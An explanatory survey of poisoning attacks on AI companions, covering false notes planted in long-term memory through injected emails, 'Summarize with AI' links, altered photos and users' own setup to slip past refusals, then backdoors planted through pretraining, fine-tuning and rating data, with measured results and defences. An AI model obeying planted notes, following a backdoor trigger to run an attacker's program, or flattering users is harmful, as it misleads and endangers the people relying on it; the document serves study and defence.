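A malicious letter can do more harm if the companion saves a note about it than if the companion forgets it after one reply, because the letter can then influence replies months later, in conversations where nobody mentions it. Most of the experiments below tested general assistants or memory software with invented users, but one audit of commercial products included the companion app Replika.

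### How a conversation becomes a note

Suppose the user tells her companion that the hospital has moved her appointment to Tuesday at ten. *ER-MIA* (Piehl, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mem0, a memory system built for commercial products, processes this in two steps. A language model first reads the new messages, some recent ones and a summary of the whole conversation, and extracts the facts that seem worth keeping. The software then finds the existing notes most similar to each fact, and the model decides whether to add a note, update one, delete one or do nothing. If an old note gives the appointment as Monday, the model should update it.

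A-mem, a research system, stores each note with keywords, tags, a timestamp and a description of its context. It then links the new note to related ones and may revise those too.

Both systems save memories without the user asking, and so do commercial assistants. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) cites an earlier study in which ChatGPT had stored 96% of its memories without the user initiating them. This is convenient, but it means the model will save a false statement if it looks plausible and important.

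### How the companion chooses notes

When the user asks a question, the software compares the embedding of her question, q, with the embedding of each stored note, m. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|).

The numerator is found by multiplying the two lists of numbers item by item and adding up the results. The denominator treats each list as an arrow and is the product of the two arrows' lengths. The result is 1 if the arrows point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The software adds the notes with the highest scores, often the top ten, to the model's input.

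Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the weakness. Let the question "When is my hospital appointment?" have the embedding (1, 0). The true note, "They've moved me to Tuesday at ten", has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). An attacker's note, "The hospital appointment is on Thursday at three", has the embedding (0.96, 0.28). All three arrows have length 1, so the scores are

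true note: 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.80,
planted note: 1 × 0.96 + 0 × 0.28 = 0.96.

The planted note ranks first because its wording is closer to the question. People rarely phrase what they tell a friend like the question they will ask later, so an attacker who can guess the question can write a note that matches it more closely than the user's own words do. The formula does not account for whether a note is true or who supplied it.

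### How false notes get in

*MEMORY Wins All* (2026) groups earlier attacks by how they reach memory: through direct access to the stored notes, the attacker's own queries and files, outside content that an agent reads, or messages from other agents. A stranger attacking a private companion would mostly depend on outside content, such as an email with a prompt injection that tells the companion to save something. Early attacks of this kind were fairly impractical. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), one attack through web pages worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times, so a memory system that removes duplicates would have stopped it.

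The best-known attack through queries is MINJA, which Dong and colleagues published in 2025. It targets agents whose memory many people share. The attacker asks questions that lead the agent step by step to a false association, and signals that it is worth remembering. She then shortens the suspicious part with each question until the stored record is brief and plausible. Dong and colleagues reported that the agents stored over 95% of the malicious records and that the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on most datasets.

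Those tests started with little or nothing in memory. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* repeated the attack on an agent that searches health records, to try to make it return another patient's data. With GPT-4o-mini and an empty memory, the attack succeeded in 62% of cases. With six genuine records already in memory, two of them about the patient in question, it succeeded in 6.67%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell from 52.94% to zero. The test used only one pair of patients and one question, and the agent compared texts by counting differing characters instead of using embeddings. The results still suggest that the attack is easier on a new companion, or on a subject the user has never discussed.

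### What false notes do to the answers

In February 2026, Piehl and colleagues tested how much false notes harm a memory that also contains the truth. They used LoCoMo, a set of long conversations over many sessions, with questions about what the speakers said. They combined Mem0 and A-mem with three openly available models: Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (27 billion) and GPT-oss (20 billion). They measured answer quality by F1, which here is the word overlap between an answer and the correct one.

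In one series of tests, an attacker who had seen past conversations but did not know the future questions added false notes modelled on the genuine ones. The most damaging single type for Mem0 was a note that no information existed about a subject. With Llama 3.2, it reduced answer quality by 72.9% on Mem0 and by 13.9% on A-mem. The other two models had almost the same results on Mem0, but answer quality fell by only 4.2% for GPT-oss with A-mem.

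Nonsense notes, made by shuffling the words of genuine ones, cut Mem0's score by 38.4%. This suggests that false notes do harm partly by taking places that genuine ones would have filled. Piehl and colleagues offer two further explanations for Mem0's weakness. It keeps its notes in a fairly simple list, where false ones compete directly with true ones, and its update step may change or delete correct notes. They did not test either explanation separately.

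In another series of tests, the attacker knew the question and added a single note with a wrong answer. This cut answer quality by at least 40% for every combination of model and memory system, and by 51.6% for the worst affected. A second false note raised the largest loss to 61.6%. Retrieving more notes did not dilute the attack. When Mem0 retrieved ten notes, they included at least one false note for more than 98% of the questions, and when it retrieved thirty, they did so for nearly all questions.

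The tested systems answered poorly even before the attack. The 72.9% loss was a fall from about 21 points out of 100 to about 6, and Llama 3.2 with Mem0 had initially matched the reference answer exactly on only about 12% of the simplest questions. Larger models might detect conflicts between notes more often. The attacker also needed a way to write to the user's memory, and in the first series she had read the user's conversations too. A jealous partner with access to the user's phone fits that description better than a stranger does.

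In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) found a similar loss in a memory that worked well. The test used 120 questions from LongMemEval, another collection of long conversations, and Aegis, a memory system that Karunanidhi's own company develops. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0% after Karunanidhi planted three short false conversations per question, which made up 1.2% of the memory. One of them gave a user's number of Spotify playlists as 15 instead of 20. The false conversations contained no instructions, and a language model wrote them in one pass without testing them on the system, but the attacker knew what the user would ask.

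In the health-records test, by contrast, a few genuine records protected the agent almost completely. With GPT-4o-mini, most of the false records no longer reached the model, because the genuine ones matched the question better. With Llama-3.1-8B, the agent still accepted nearly all the false records, but the model used the right patient's data, probably because it followed the example of the genuine ones. Piehl and Karunanidhi both planted notes that closely resembled the questions or the genuine notes, and in their tests genuine memories gave much less protection.

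### False memories from altered pictures

Many companions accept photographs, and some memory systems store them along with the text. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque, July 2026) showed that an attacker can exploit this by changing only the picture. The attacker takes a photograph that the user is about to share and picks a second picture with a contradictory meaning. The attacker then alters the photograph in 1,000 small steps until image models read it as if it were the second picture, changing each colour value by no more than 16 in total on a scale of 0 to 255. This refines the gradient-sign attack on handwritten digits. The attacker computes the gradients on three freely available image models and relies on the altered photograph also fooling the unknown model behind the assistant.

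For example, a nearly invisible change to a user's photo of a healthy lunch might make the assistant later remember a high-calorie meal and adjust its dietary advice. Bouzidi and colleagues tested five memory systems with GPT-4o. When the altered picture replaced one that the user had already described in words, the later answer resembled the attacker's picture in 61.6% of cases, almost as often as when the attacker's picture was openly swapped in (67.9%). When the altered picture introduced a new subject, the answer contained the false claim in 58.4% of cases.

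The share of correct answers fell by about 17 percentage points, much less than 61.6% might suggest, because the assistant could often recover the truth from the surrounding conversation. The 58.4% figure is also imprecise. The results for each memory system with GPT-4o are all multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests about 16 test questions per system. The attacker must get hold of the picture before the assistant does, for instance by tampering with the server that hosts it or with software inside the app. She could more easily put an altered picture on a web page and wait for users to share it.

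In a separate test with GPT-4o-mini, blurring each picture before the assistant described it reduced the attack's average success rate from 35.9% to 15.6%, with little effect on ordinary answers. Bouzidi and colleagues warn that newer image attacks may still work on blurred pictures. Using a language model to check the written descriptions before the system saved them had no effect, because the descriptions were fluent and plausible.

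### Users who manipulate their own companion

The attacks described so far deceive the user or another person, but a user can also plant memories to get past her own companion's restrictions. She first mentions a harmless-sounding role, hobby or project in ordinary conversation. When she later makes a harmful request on the same subject, the companion retrieves its notes from the earlier conversation and may treat them as evidence of good intentions.

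In *Beyond Similarity*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested six language models with four memory systems in June 2026. They report that the models complied with 3.9% of harmful requests without memory and 18.2% to 24.6% with it. Their results for individual models give slightly different averages, 3.1% without memory and 19.4% to 23.1% with it. Compliance rose even in models that had refused every request without memory. GPT-5.1, for example, went from 0% to between 11.2% and 14.0%.

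A company needs different defences against these two kinds of attack. If a stranger planted the note, the user would want to find and delete it, and the companion might expose it by asking her a question such as "Shall I remember this?" A user who planted the note herself would say yes, so the company has to make the model evaluate a dangerous request independently of the background it has stored about her.

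True notes can also do harm, even when nobody is attempting manipulation. In the same study, models inappropriately agreed with a user's stored beliefs about twice as often once they had memory, up from 19.3%. A companion that remembers a user's low opinion of herself might repeat it to her for months.

### "Summarize with AI" buttons

Companies have tried to plant memories in real assistants. In February 2026, Microsoft reported a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. A website offers a button labelled "Summarize with AI", which opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled message. The message contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the website's owner, for example as a trusted source for future conversations.

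Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different messages of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. Some companies used them to tell the assistant to treat the company as an authority on a subject, and the most aggressive messages contained whole advertisements for the assistant to store. All the companies were genuine businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools for adding such buttons to a website were available, and their makers advertised them as a way to build a "presence in AI memory".

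These numbers count attempts, and Microsoft published no success rate. It wrote that results varied between assistants and over time. It demonstrated the technique by getting a fictional website into an assistant's saved memories. In several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported earlier, which it mentions when discussing its own new protections.

An advertisement planted in a model's input may make the model recommend the product less often. *The Injection Paradox* (2026) hid a promotion for one brand of earphones in one of 40 documents and asked seven models for a recommendation. With the promotion, GPT models recommended the brand 23 percentage points more often, but Claude Sonnet recommended it 18 points less often and Claude Opus 46 points less often. The documents were in the current input, not in long-term memory, so saved promotions might work differently.

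Jarin and colleagues found some evidence in live products that outside text can influence what an assistant saves. In June and July 2026, they had fictional users talk to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. Some users pasted in text containing words such as "remember", as a person might when asking for help with a forwarded email. When they did, Copilot stored 25% more personal information than in ordinary conversation, Claude 15% more and Gemini 10% more. The pasted text contained no falsehoods, so the audit measured how readily the products save information, not how often an attacker could deceive them.

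Microsoft advises users to look through their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. But the audit found that the memories users could see contained about 20% less personal information than the products had stored, and that all five products still revealed some of that information after the user had deleted everything. A user who deletes a suspicious memory therefore can't be sure that it no longer influences her companion.

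### Recording where a note came from

A false statement in ordinary language contains nothing a detector can recognise. Aegis screens every note before saving it. In a separate test, this screening caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections and wrongly flagged only 1.5% of harmless texts containing suspicious words. It stopped none of Karunanidhi's 360 false conversations, because detecting them would have required the right answers.

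The software can still record how each note arrived. Aegis treats what the user types as trusted, and web pages, tool outputs and messages from other agents as untrusted. It then ranks notes by a weighted sum:

score = a · similarity + b · trust.

A planted note with similarity s₁ and trust t₁ outranks a genuine one with similarity s₂ and trust t₂ if

s₁ − s₂ > (b / a)(t₂ − t₁).

With the original weights in Aegis, the right-hand side was 0.175. In the hospital example, the planted note leads by 0.96 − 0.80 = 0.16, so the true note would narrowly win. But in Karunanidhi's experiment, wording the false notes like the questions raised their similarity by 0.32, and the defence made no measurable difference.

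Karunanidhi then increased the weight of trust, which raised the limit to about 0.54. In a memory where most untrusted notes were harmless, this lifted accuracy under attack from 31.7% to 70.0%. But the higher limit held back every untrusted note, whether true or false. When the correct answers came from untrusted sources, the ranking excluded every note containing them, and accuracy fell to 4.2%.

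This drawback matters for a companion. Most of what it knows comes from the user and would count as trusted, but the time of her appointment may come from the hospital's email. With the stronger setting, the companion might retrieve an old remark about hospitals instead of the appointment. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many places in the selection untrusted notes may take, for instance three out of ten, instead of lowering their scores. That would leave room for the hospital's email and keep false notes from taking every place, but Karunanidhi has not built it.

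The label marking an email as untrusted can get lost when the companion summarises the email in its own words. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) calls this laundering. An attacker can also have a trusted tool repeat the false statement, or plant several notes that seem to confirm one another. In tests with eight advanced models, laundering attacks succeeded up to 68% of the time against existing defences. The paper's proposed defence permanently records the origin of each note when saving it, and lets a note gain authority only through independent confirmation. It stopped every attack in the tests without blocking any legitimate functions, but the same researchers built both the defence and the test.

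Some systems estimate trust from the content of a note instead. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that confident wording is enough to earn a false note high trust. It proposes

trust = min(trust in the source, trust in the content),

so a well-written email can never earn more trust than emails in general. The health-records study also tried to score content and had trouble setting the threshold. A strict one rejected every record, and a lenient one missed subtle attacks.

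These labels might not have stopped the "Summarize with AI" buttons. The link puts the advertisement in the message box, so the software may treat it as something the user typed. A company would have to label messages from links separately.

### Asking the user and checking for contradictions

A companion could ask before it saves anything. The user who clicked a summary button would then see a question about trusting a company she had never heard of, and she would probably refuse. The studies above did not measure how well this works. Constant questions would also be tiresome. If users initiate only 4% of saved notes, asking about the rest would mean about 24 questions for each note the user requested, and she would soon agree without reading them. It might be enough to ask only about notes that come from outside sources or concern money, health or contact details.

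Saving less to memory would also reduce the risk. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared agents on a new set of memory attacks and found that those designed to save and retrieve memories more readily were easier to exploit. But people choose a companion partly because it remembers small things they never asked it to keep, such as the name of a colleague they dislike.

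The software can also compare each new note with the old ones. If an old note puts the appointment on Tuesday and a new one puts it on Thursday, the companion could ask the user which is right. A contradiction alone doesn't show which note is false, because appointments move and people change their minds. Mem0 already deletes old notes that new ones contradict, and Piehl and colleagues point out that an attacker can use this to delete true notes. They suggest keeping both versions and marking them as disputed. They have not tested this idea, and it would not help when a false note concerns something the user has never mentioned.

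### Learning which notes fit a question

The ranking itself can also learn from examples. Zhang and colleagues built MemGate, a small neural network that sits between the stored notes and the language model. For each pair of question and note, it produces a list of numbers g between 0 and 1 and multiplies the note's embedding by them, item by item, before computing the similarity:

score = cos(q, g ⊙ m),

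where ⊙ stands for this multiplication. In the hospital example, suppose the network gives the planted note g = (0.1, 1). Its embedding becomes (0.096, 0.28), and its score falls from 0.96 to about 0.32, well below the true note's 0.80.

The network learned from 1,640 invented examples, each with a question, a note that should influence the answer and one that should not. Training used a variant of direct preference optimisation, the method behind Meta-SecAlign, with ordinary cosine similarity as the reference. A penalty kept g close to 1 for useful notes so that the network did not learn to suppress every note.

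Zhang and colleagues tested MemGate with GPT-4o-mini on OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's own computer. MemGate reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded with the help of planted background from 16.8% to 4.4%. The agent let private details slip into unrelated tasks in 3.5% of cases, down from 27.0%. Its memory score on LoCoMo rose slightly from 38.9 to 40.8, probably because the model received fewer irrelevant notes. The median search time increased from 1.47 to 1.59 seconds, which a user would hardly notice.

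These figures cover users who manipulate their own agent and true notes that appear in the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues did not test false facts from outsiders, or attackers who knew about MemGate. The network learns whether a note is relevant to a question, and a false appointment time is relevant to a question about the appointment. In practice, it might therefore not produce the low values of g in the example unless it also received the note's origin. MemGate reduced excessive agreement with the user's stored beliefs only from 33.5% to 31.5% of cases. This problem is particularly relevant to companions, and filtering the notes may not solve it, because even without memory the same model agreed too readily in 25.0% of cases.

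## Poisoning the data a companion learns from

An attacker who corrupts the data a model learns from can change the companion for everyone who uses it, whereas a false note in memory misleads only one user's companion. Users can't undo the change by deleting a note. The experiments below trained language models, software agents and small image classifiers, but none poisoned a dedicated companion app.

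### Three ways in

A companion's model learns in stages, each with its own source of data. In pretraining, the longest stage, it learns to continue text taken mostly from the public web. A company then fine-tunes it on a smaller set of examples, such as dialogues that show how a character should talk. Many companies also train it on users' ratings of its replies.

Anyone can publish text on the web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can change what a listed page contains before a company downloads it. Poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, would cost about $60 this way, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026).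 A company that builds a companion on another firm's model inherits the effects of any poisoned data used to train it.

Fine-tuning examples are harder to reach, but outside contractors often supply them, and Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could infiltrate a contractor. Users' conversations are another source, since some companion apps train on them. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies attacks that divide the poison between two training stages, with some in the fine-tuning examples and some in the ratings.

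In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to learn from the people who talked to it. Some users got it to post racist and abusive messages, partly by telling it to repeat their words, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Companies now usually collect conversations and ratings first and train a new version on them later. The delay gives them time to filter the data and test the result, but if poisoned data gets through, it affects all users at once, and the model may still behave normally in every test.

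### Choosing the poison

Poisoning is a problem with two levels. The attacker chooses the data, and the company's training then chooses the parameters:

min_{P: |P| ≤ k} A(θ_P), where θ_P = argmin_θ L(θ; D ∪ P).

D is the company's clean data, P is the attacker's poison and k is the number of examples she can place. The company trains on D and P together and gets the parameters θ_P that minimise its ordinary loss L. The attacker's loss A is low if the resulting model shows the behaviour she wants when the trigger is present and acts normally otherwise. Suppose she wants a companion to recommend a fraudulent fund whenever a user mentions an inheritance. She can't set the parameters directly, so she has to find examples that make the company's training produce this behaviour.

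Testing every candidate set would take a full training run each time. The attacker can instead estimate the effect of one example p from a single training step of size η on a model of her own:

change in A ≈ −η ∇A · ∇L(p).

The attacker wants the estimate to be as negative as possible, and it is most negative when the step that teaches the model p also moves it towards the behaviour she wants. Souly and colleagues cite work that used gradients in a similar way to make a model learn a response to a secret prompt that never appeared in the training data, so a filter looking for that prompt would have found nothing.

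A simpler use of language models is to write the poisoned data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had one write documents on thousands of technical topics in dozens of styles, all containing the same association between a trigger and an action. They varied the documents so that a model trained on them would learn a rule and apply it in situations the documents did not cover.

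### How a trigger becomes tied to a response

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. If nonsense always follows a certain phrase in the training data, the model learns to predict nonsense after that phrase, and the rest of its behaviour barely changes. Fine-tuning is less straightforward because a poisoned example contains both a trigger and a task, and the model could associate the unwanted behaviour with either.

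Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can make a poisoning attack succeed. They told one copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then trained another copy on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German. The trained model never answered Michael in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists to the training data, written for other users without the German instruction, the model answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and everyone else in English. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, and using twenty times as many without clean data produced German in at most 4.0% of answers.

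Their explanation is a regression model with one feature for the task and one for the trigger. The expected strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

S = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples and q measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists associating the behaviour with the task and with the trigger. A short name is a weak signal compared with a whole task, so c is much larger than a.

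With the researchers' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the poison alone gives S ≈ 0.03. The model associates German with number lists, which nobody asks for in conversation. After 1,000 closely matching clean examples, S is about 0.37, and after 100,000 it is about 0.76. The clean examples teach the model that number lists alone don't predict German, so it associates German with the name instead. If the added data are unrelated (q = 0), S stays at 0.03. The formula reproduces the general pattern, but Clarke and colleagues call it a simplified hypothesis. It can't explain why one model did learn the backdoor from very large amounts of poison alone.

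A second experiment is closer to companionship because it changed the model's persona. In 600 poisoned examples, a user named Michael asked for the name of a bird and received one that had gone out of use since the 19th century. After training on these alone, Qwen3-8B responded to Michael like someone from the 19th century in 8.1% of cases. Adding 20,000 clean examples, which used bird names still current today, raised the figure to 71.9%, although the researchers found their automatic judge lenient. If a user's name can be a trigger, an attacker could in principle target one person while the companion behaves normally with users who have other names.

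*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors with subtler triggers, made up of several short strings scattered over a conversation. If a companion keeps a long history with each user, these strings have plenty of time to accumulate.

### Do larger models need more poison?

Researchers used to measure poisoned text as a share of the training data. This implied that larger models were safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to write more to reach the same share. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested this in the largest such experiment up to then.

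The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training text. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary one, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in random tokens. For the two smaller sizes, the researchers also trained versions with half and twice as much clean text. They trained three models for every combination, 72 in total.

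The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger, a deliberately harmless behaviour. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's text, a score for how unpredictable it is, with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 already meant visibly damaged text. At every model size, the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

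Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the effect had depended on that share, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents for the same result. At each size, the backdoor appeared after the model had seen a similar number of poisoned documents, regardless of the amount of clean text. Results varied more by size with 250 documents than with 500. According to Anthropic's account of the study, 250 documents raised the smallest model's perplexity by only about 240, roughly half as much as the larger models'. With 500, the results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart.

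The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only if a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned ones.

The study's largest model was small by commercial standards, and the researchers did not check whether the pretraining backdoors survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that producing gibberish is a far simpler behaviour than stealing data, so the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could plant a data-stealing backdoor in a leading model.

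### From gibberish to harmful actions

Later work supports the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed varies widely. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for making fine-tuned Llama models with one and eight billion parameters comply with harmful requests. The threshold stayed about the same for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. *SilentCall* (2026) planted hidden tool calls in an agent with four billion parameters and compared 161 training runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, even when they made up almost half the data, and success became common at about 1,000. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a model with seven billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion.

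Hu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor from pretraining survives later clean training, a question the October 2025 study had left open. They trained three models of up to four billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which up to 0.1% were poison. They then used only clean data to train the models as agents that run commands on a computer. The attacker's goal was to make the agent download and run a program the attacker chose.

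Two kinds of trigger gave very different results. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was an ordinary file path containing a certain company's name, which the user's own request might include. A test prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts worked.

| Parameters | Ordinary file path | Planted rare string |
|---|---|---|
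| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The form of the poison mattered even more. These results come from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, like a manual. Documents that imitated conversations with an agent reached only 3.2% for the file path and 0.0% for the rare string at the largest size. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites a habit of replying more easily than a belief about what a situation requires. The prose documents are also harder for a filter to recognise.

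The amount of poisoned data is less alarming than the 92.7% result. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the corpus contained roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish attack. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts. The researchers did not test the file path with smaller amounts. They also used the same corpus size for every model, so the experiment shows that larger models were more susceptible, but not whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the corpus grows.

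Ordinary words are the more worrying triggers for a companion. Users bring up subjects like inheritance and divorce themselves, so a backdoor that responds to those words would need no further action from the attacker. Nobody has shown that poisoned web text can plant advice of this kind, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether behaviour beyond repeating a fixed string would last as well.

### Poisoning by rating

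A user who only rates replies can't write training examples, because the model writes the text. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a user can still teach the model something false. The attacker phrases questions so that the model gives a false answer about half the time, then rates the false answers up and the true ones down. The attack needs both true and false answers for the same reason that the reinforcement learning described earlier does.

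The researchers simulated this by training Zephyr-7B, an openly available model, on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them poisoned. In multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, the model chose the false statement 65% of the time, up from 5%. For invented financial news, the figure rose from 34% to 80.7%, and it was still 73% with 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones. A standard test of general knowledge showed no sign of the attack.

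When the model answered in its own words, it mostly reverted to what it had learned before the poisoning. Only 16% of its answers contained the false claim, even when 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were poisoned. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of open answers after 200 poisoned ratings. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to strengthen something a model already does than to teach it a new fact. Results also depended on the training method. With direct preference optimisation, the false claim appeared in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open ones.

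Some of the attack's assumptions fit companion apps. Users can choose what to ask, many apps reserve the right to train on conversations, and several people could coordinate, as Tay's users did. Other assumptions are doubtful. The attack requires a company to use hundreds of similar ratings from one person, which a limit per account would prevent. It also requires the company to train its own model, which a company that rents one may not do. Above all, people talk to companions in open conversation, where the attack was poor at planting false facts.

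A companion's manner may be an easier target than its knowledge. Models can already flatter, agree too readily or discourage a user from leaving, so an attacker's ratings would only have to strengthen an existing tendency. Hillel and colleagues did not test this, but they cite OpenAI's 2025 account of excessive flattery in one of its models as a risk of learning from feedback. No attacker was involved in that case. A company that looked only for malicious accounts would miss the same change when sincere users who like flattery cause it.

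### Filtering and tracing the data

The simplest defence is to remove poisoned data before training. False alarms made detectors impractical for screening a companion's messages, but they matter little here. If a filter wrongly discards 1% of harmless web pages, the company loses 1% of its text and users don't notice.

The poisoned documents that a filter misses are the harder problem. If an attacker publishes n documents and the filter catches a share R of them, n(1 − R) remain. A filter that catches 90% would reduce 250 documents to 25, well below the 100 that failed in the October 2025 study. But an attacker who expects the filter can publish 2,500, so that 250 remain. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that filtering by quality can remove most poisoned fine-tuning data, but that may not be enough if an attack's success depends on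 how many poisoned documents remain.

Anthropic nevertheless thinks poisoning somewhat favours the defender. The attacker must commit to her documents first, and the company can then inspect the data and the finished model. In prompt injection, by contrast, the attacker can study a defence before she writes her text.

Inspection can miss poisoned data, as it could have with the number lists that taught a model to speak German. Nothing in the lists looked suspicious, and a model trained on them alone behaved normally. A company that tested each supplier's data separately would have approved both the poisoned and the clean lists. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that reveal where an example came from, such as a supplier's template, before mixing the data, but they have not tested this. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes having a language model rewrite the training examples. Rewriting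 could remove an odd trigger phrase, though probably not a name or subject that the example needs to make sense.

If a finished companion gives a suspicious reply, its developer can look for the examples responsible. The calculation is the same as the attacker's. For each training example z, the developer computes

influence(z) ≈ η ∇L(z) · ∇L(reply),

which estimates how much a training step on z made the reply more likely. Examples with unusually high values deserve a closer look. This works only after somebody has seen the backdoor in action, and it treats each example separately. In the regression model above, the clean examples also strengthen the backdoor, so a ranking of this kind might point to thousands of innocent ones.

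### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

A company that rents or downloads a model can't inspect its training data. It can try to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a text t that produces the same bad reply y after many different prompts x:

t* = argmax_t E_x [ log π_θ(y | x, t) ].

This resembles the GCG attack, except that the defender runs the search. The defender has to guess the bad reply, and the search may return a string that would mislead any model, even one without a backdoor.

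Microsoft's "Trigger in the Haystack" scanner avoids the guess. Models memorise some of their training data, so the scanner has the suspect model generate text freely and searches the output for traces of poisoned data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this premise on a model with a backdoor related to an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 generated texts related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The study's own scoring method ranked it second, behind a meaningless string of digits. The test covered the sampling step on a single backdoor, not the whole scanner.

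An approximate trigger is sometimes enough to activate a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger also produced the harmful behaviour, wherever they appeared in the prompt. But in Souly and colleagues' experiments, similar-looking triggers mostly had no effect. A defender therefore can't know in advance how close a guess has to be to the real trigger.

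Researchers can also look inside the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with one and eight billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It divided their internal activity into features, some of which identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly. But these features did not necessarily control the language switch, so turning them off might have no effect. Removing certain other features did suppress the switch.

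Attackers who poison too much of the data are easier to catch. In *SilentCall*, a model trained on more poisoned than harmless examples also misbehaved without the trigger, so ordinary testing would reveal the problem. If the dataset is small, the attacker therefore has little room between too few poisoned examples and too many. She has far more room if a company fine-tunes on 50,000 dialogues, since 1,000 poisoned ones would be only 2% of the total. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden backdoors, concludes that detecting and removing them is still hard enough to need more research.

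### Training the backdoor away

More training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean text only. The backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned data had been distributed. They did not find a rule for how long a developer should continue the clean training.

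Clean training did not protect Hu and colleagues' agents from the poisoning. In the largest model, the attack's success rate for the file path was low after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned to act as an agent. The rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning on clean examples, 91.3% after training on preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. A company that tested the pretrained model and found nothing would have been falsely reassured. Tests of ability would not have revealed the poisoning either, since poisoned and clean models performed almost equally well.

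Retraining from scratch without the poison is the surest remedy, but it requires finding the poison first and paying for the whole training again. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's actions before it takes them. Such a check could stop a companion from running a stranger's program, whatever the trigger, but not from recommending a fraudulent fund in conversation.

### A security tool with poisoned records

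Defensive tools that learn from data have the same weakness. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) studies a tool that could protect the servers behind a companion, among other things. The tool compares new network traffic with 2,000 labelled records of past traffic, retrieves the five most similar and has a language model decide whether the traffic is an attack. As with false memories, the poison enters a store of records and leaves the model unchanged.

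The researchers copied records of attacks, labelled the copies harmless and put them back. A new attack then retrieved records that looked just like it and were marked as safe. Their main defence checks whether a record's label fits its content. If d is the distance from a record's embedding to the average of the class on its label, and d_min the distance to the nearest class average, the record receives a penalty of about

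(d − d_min) / d.

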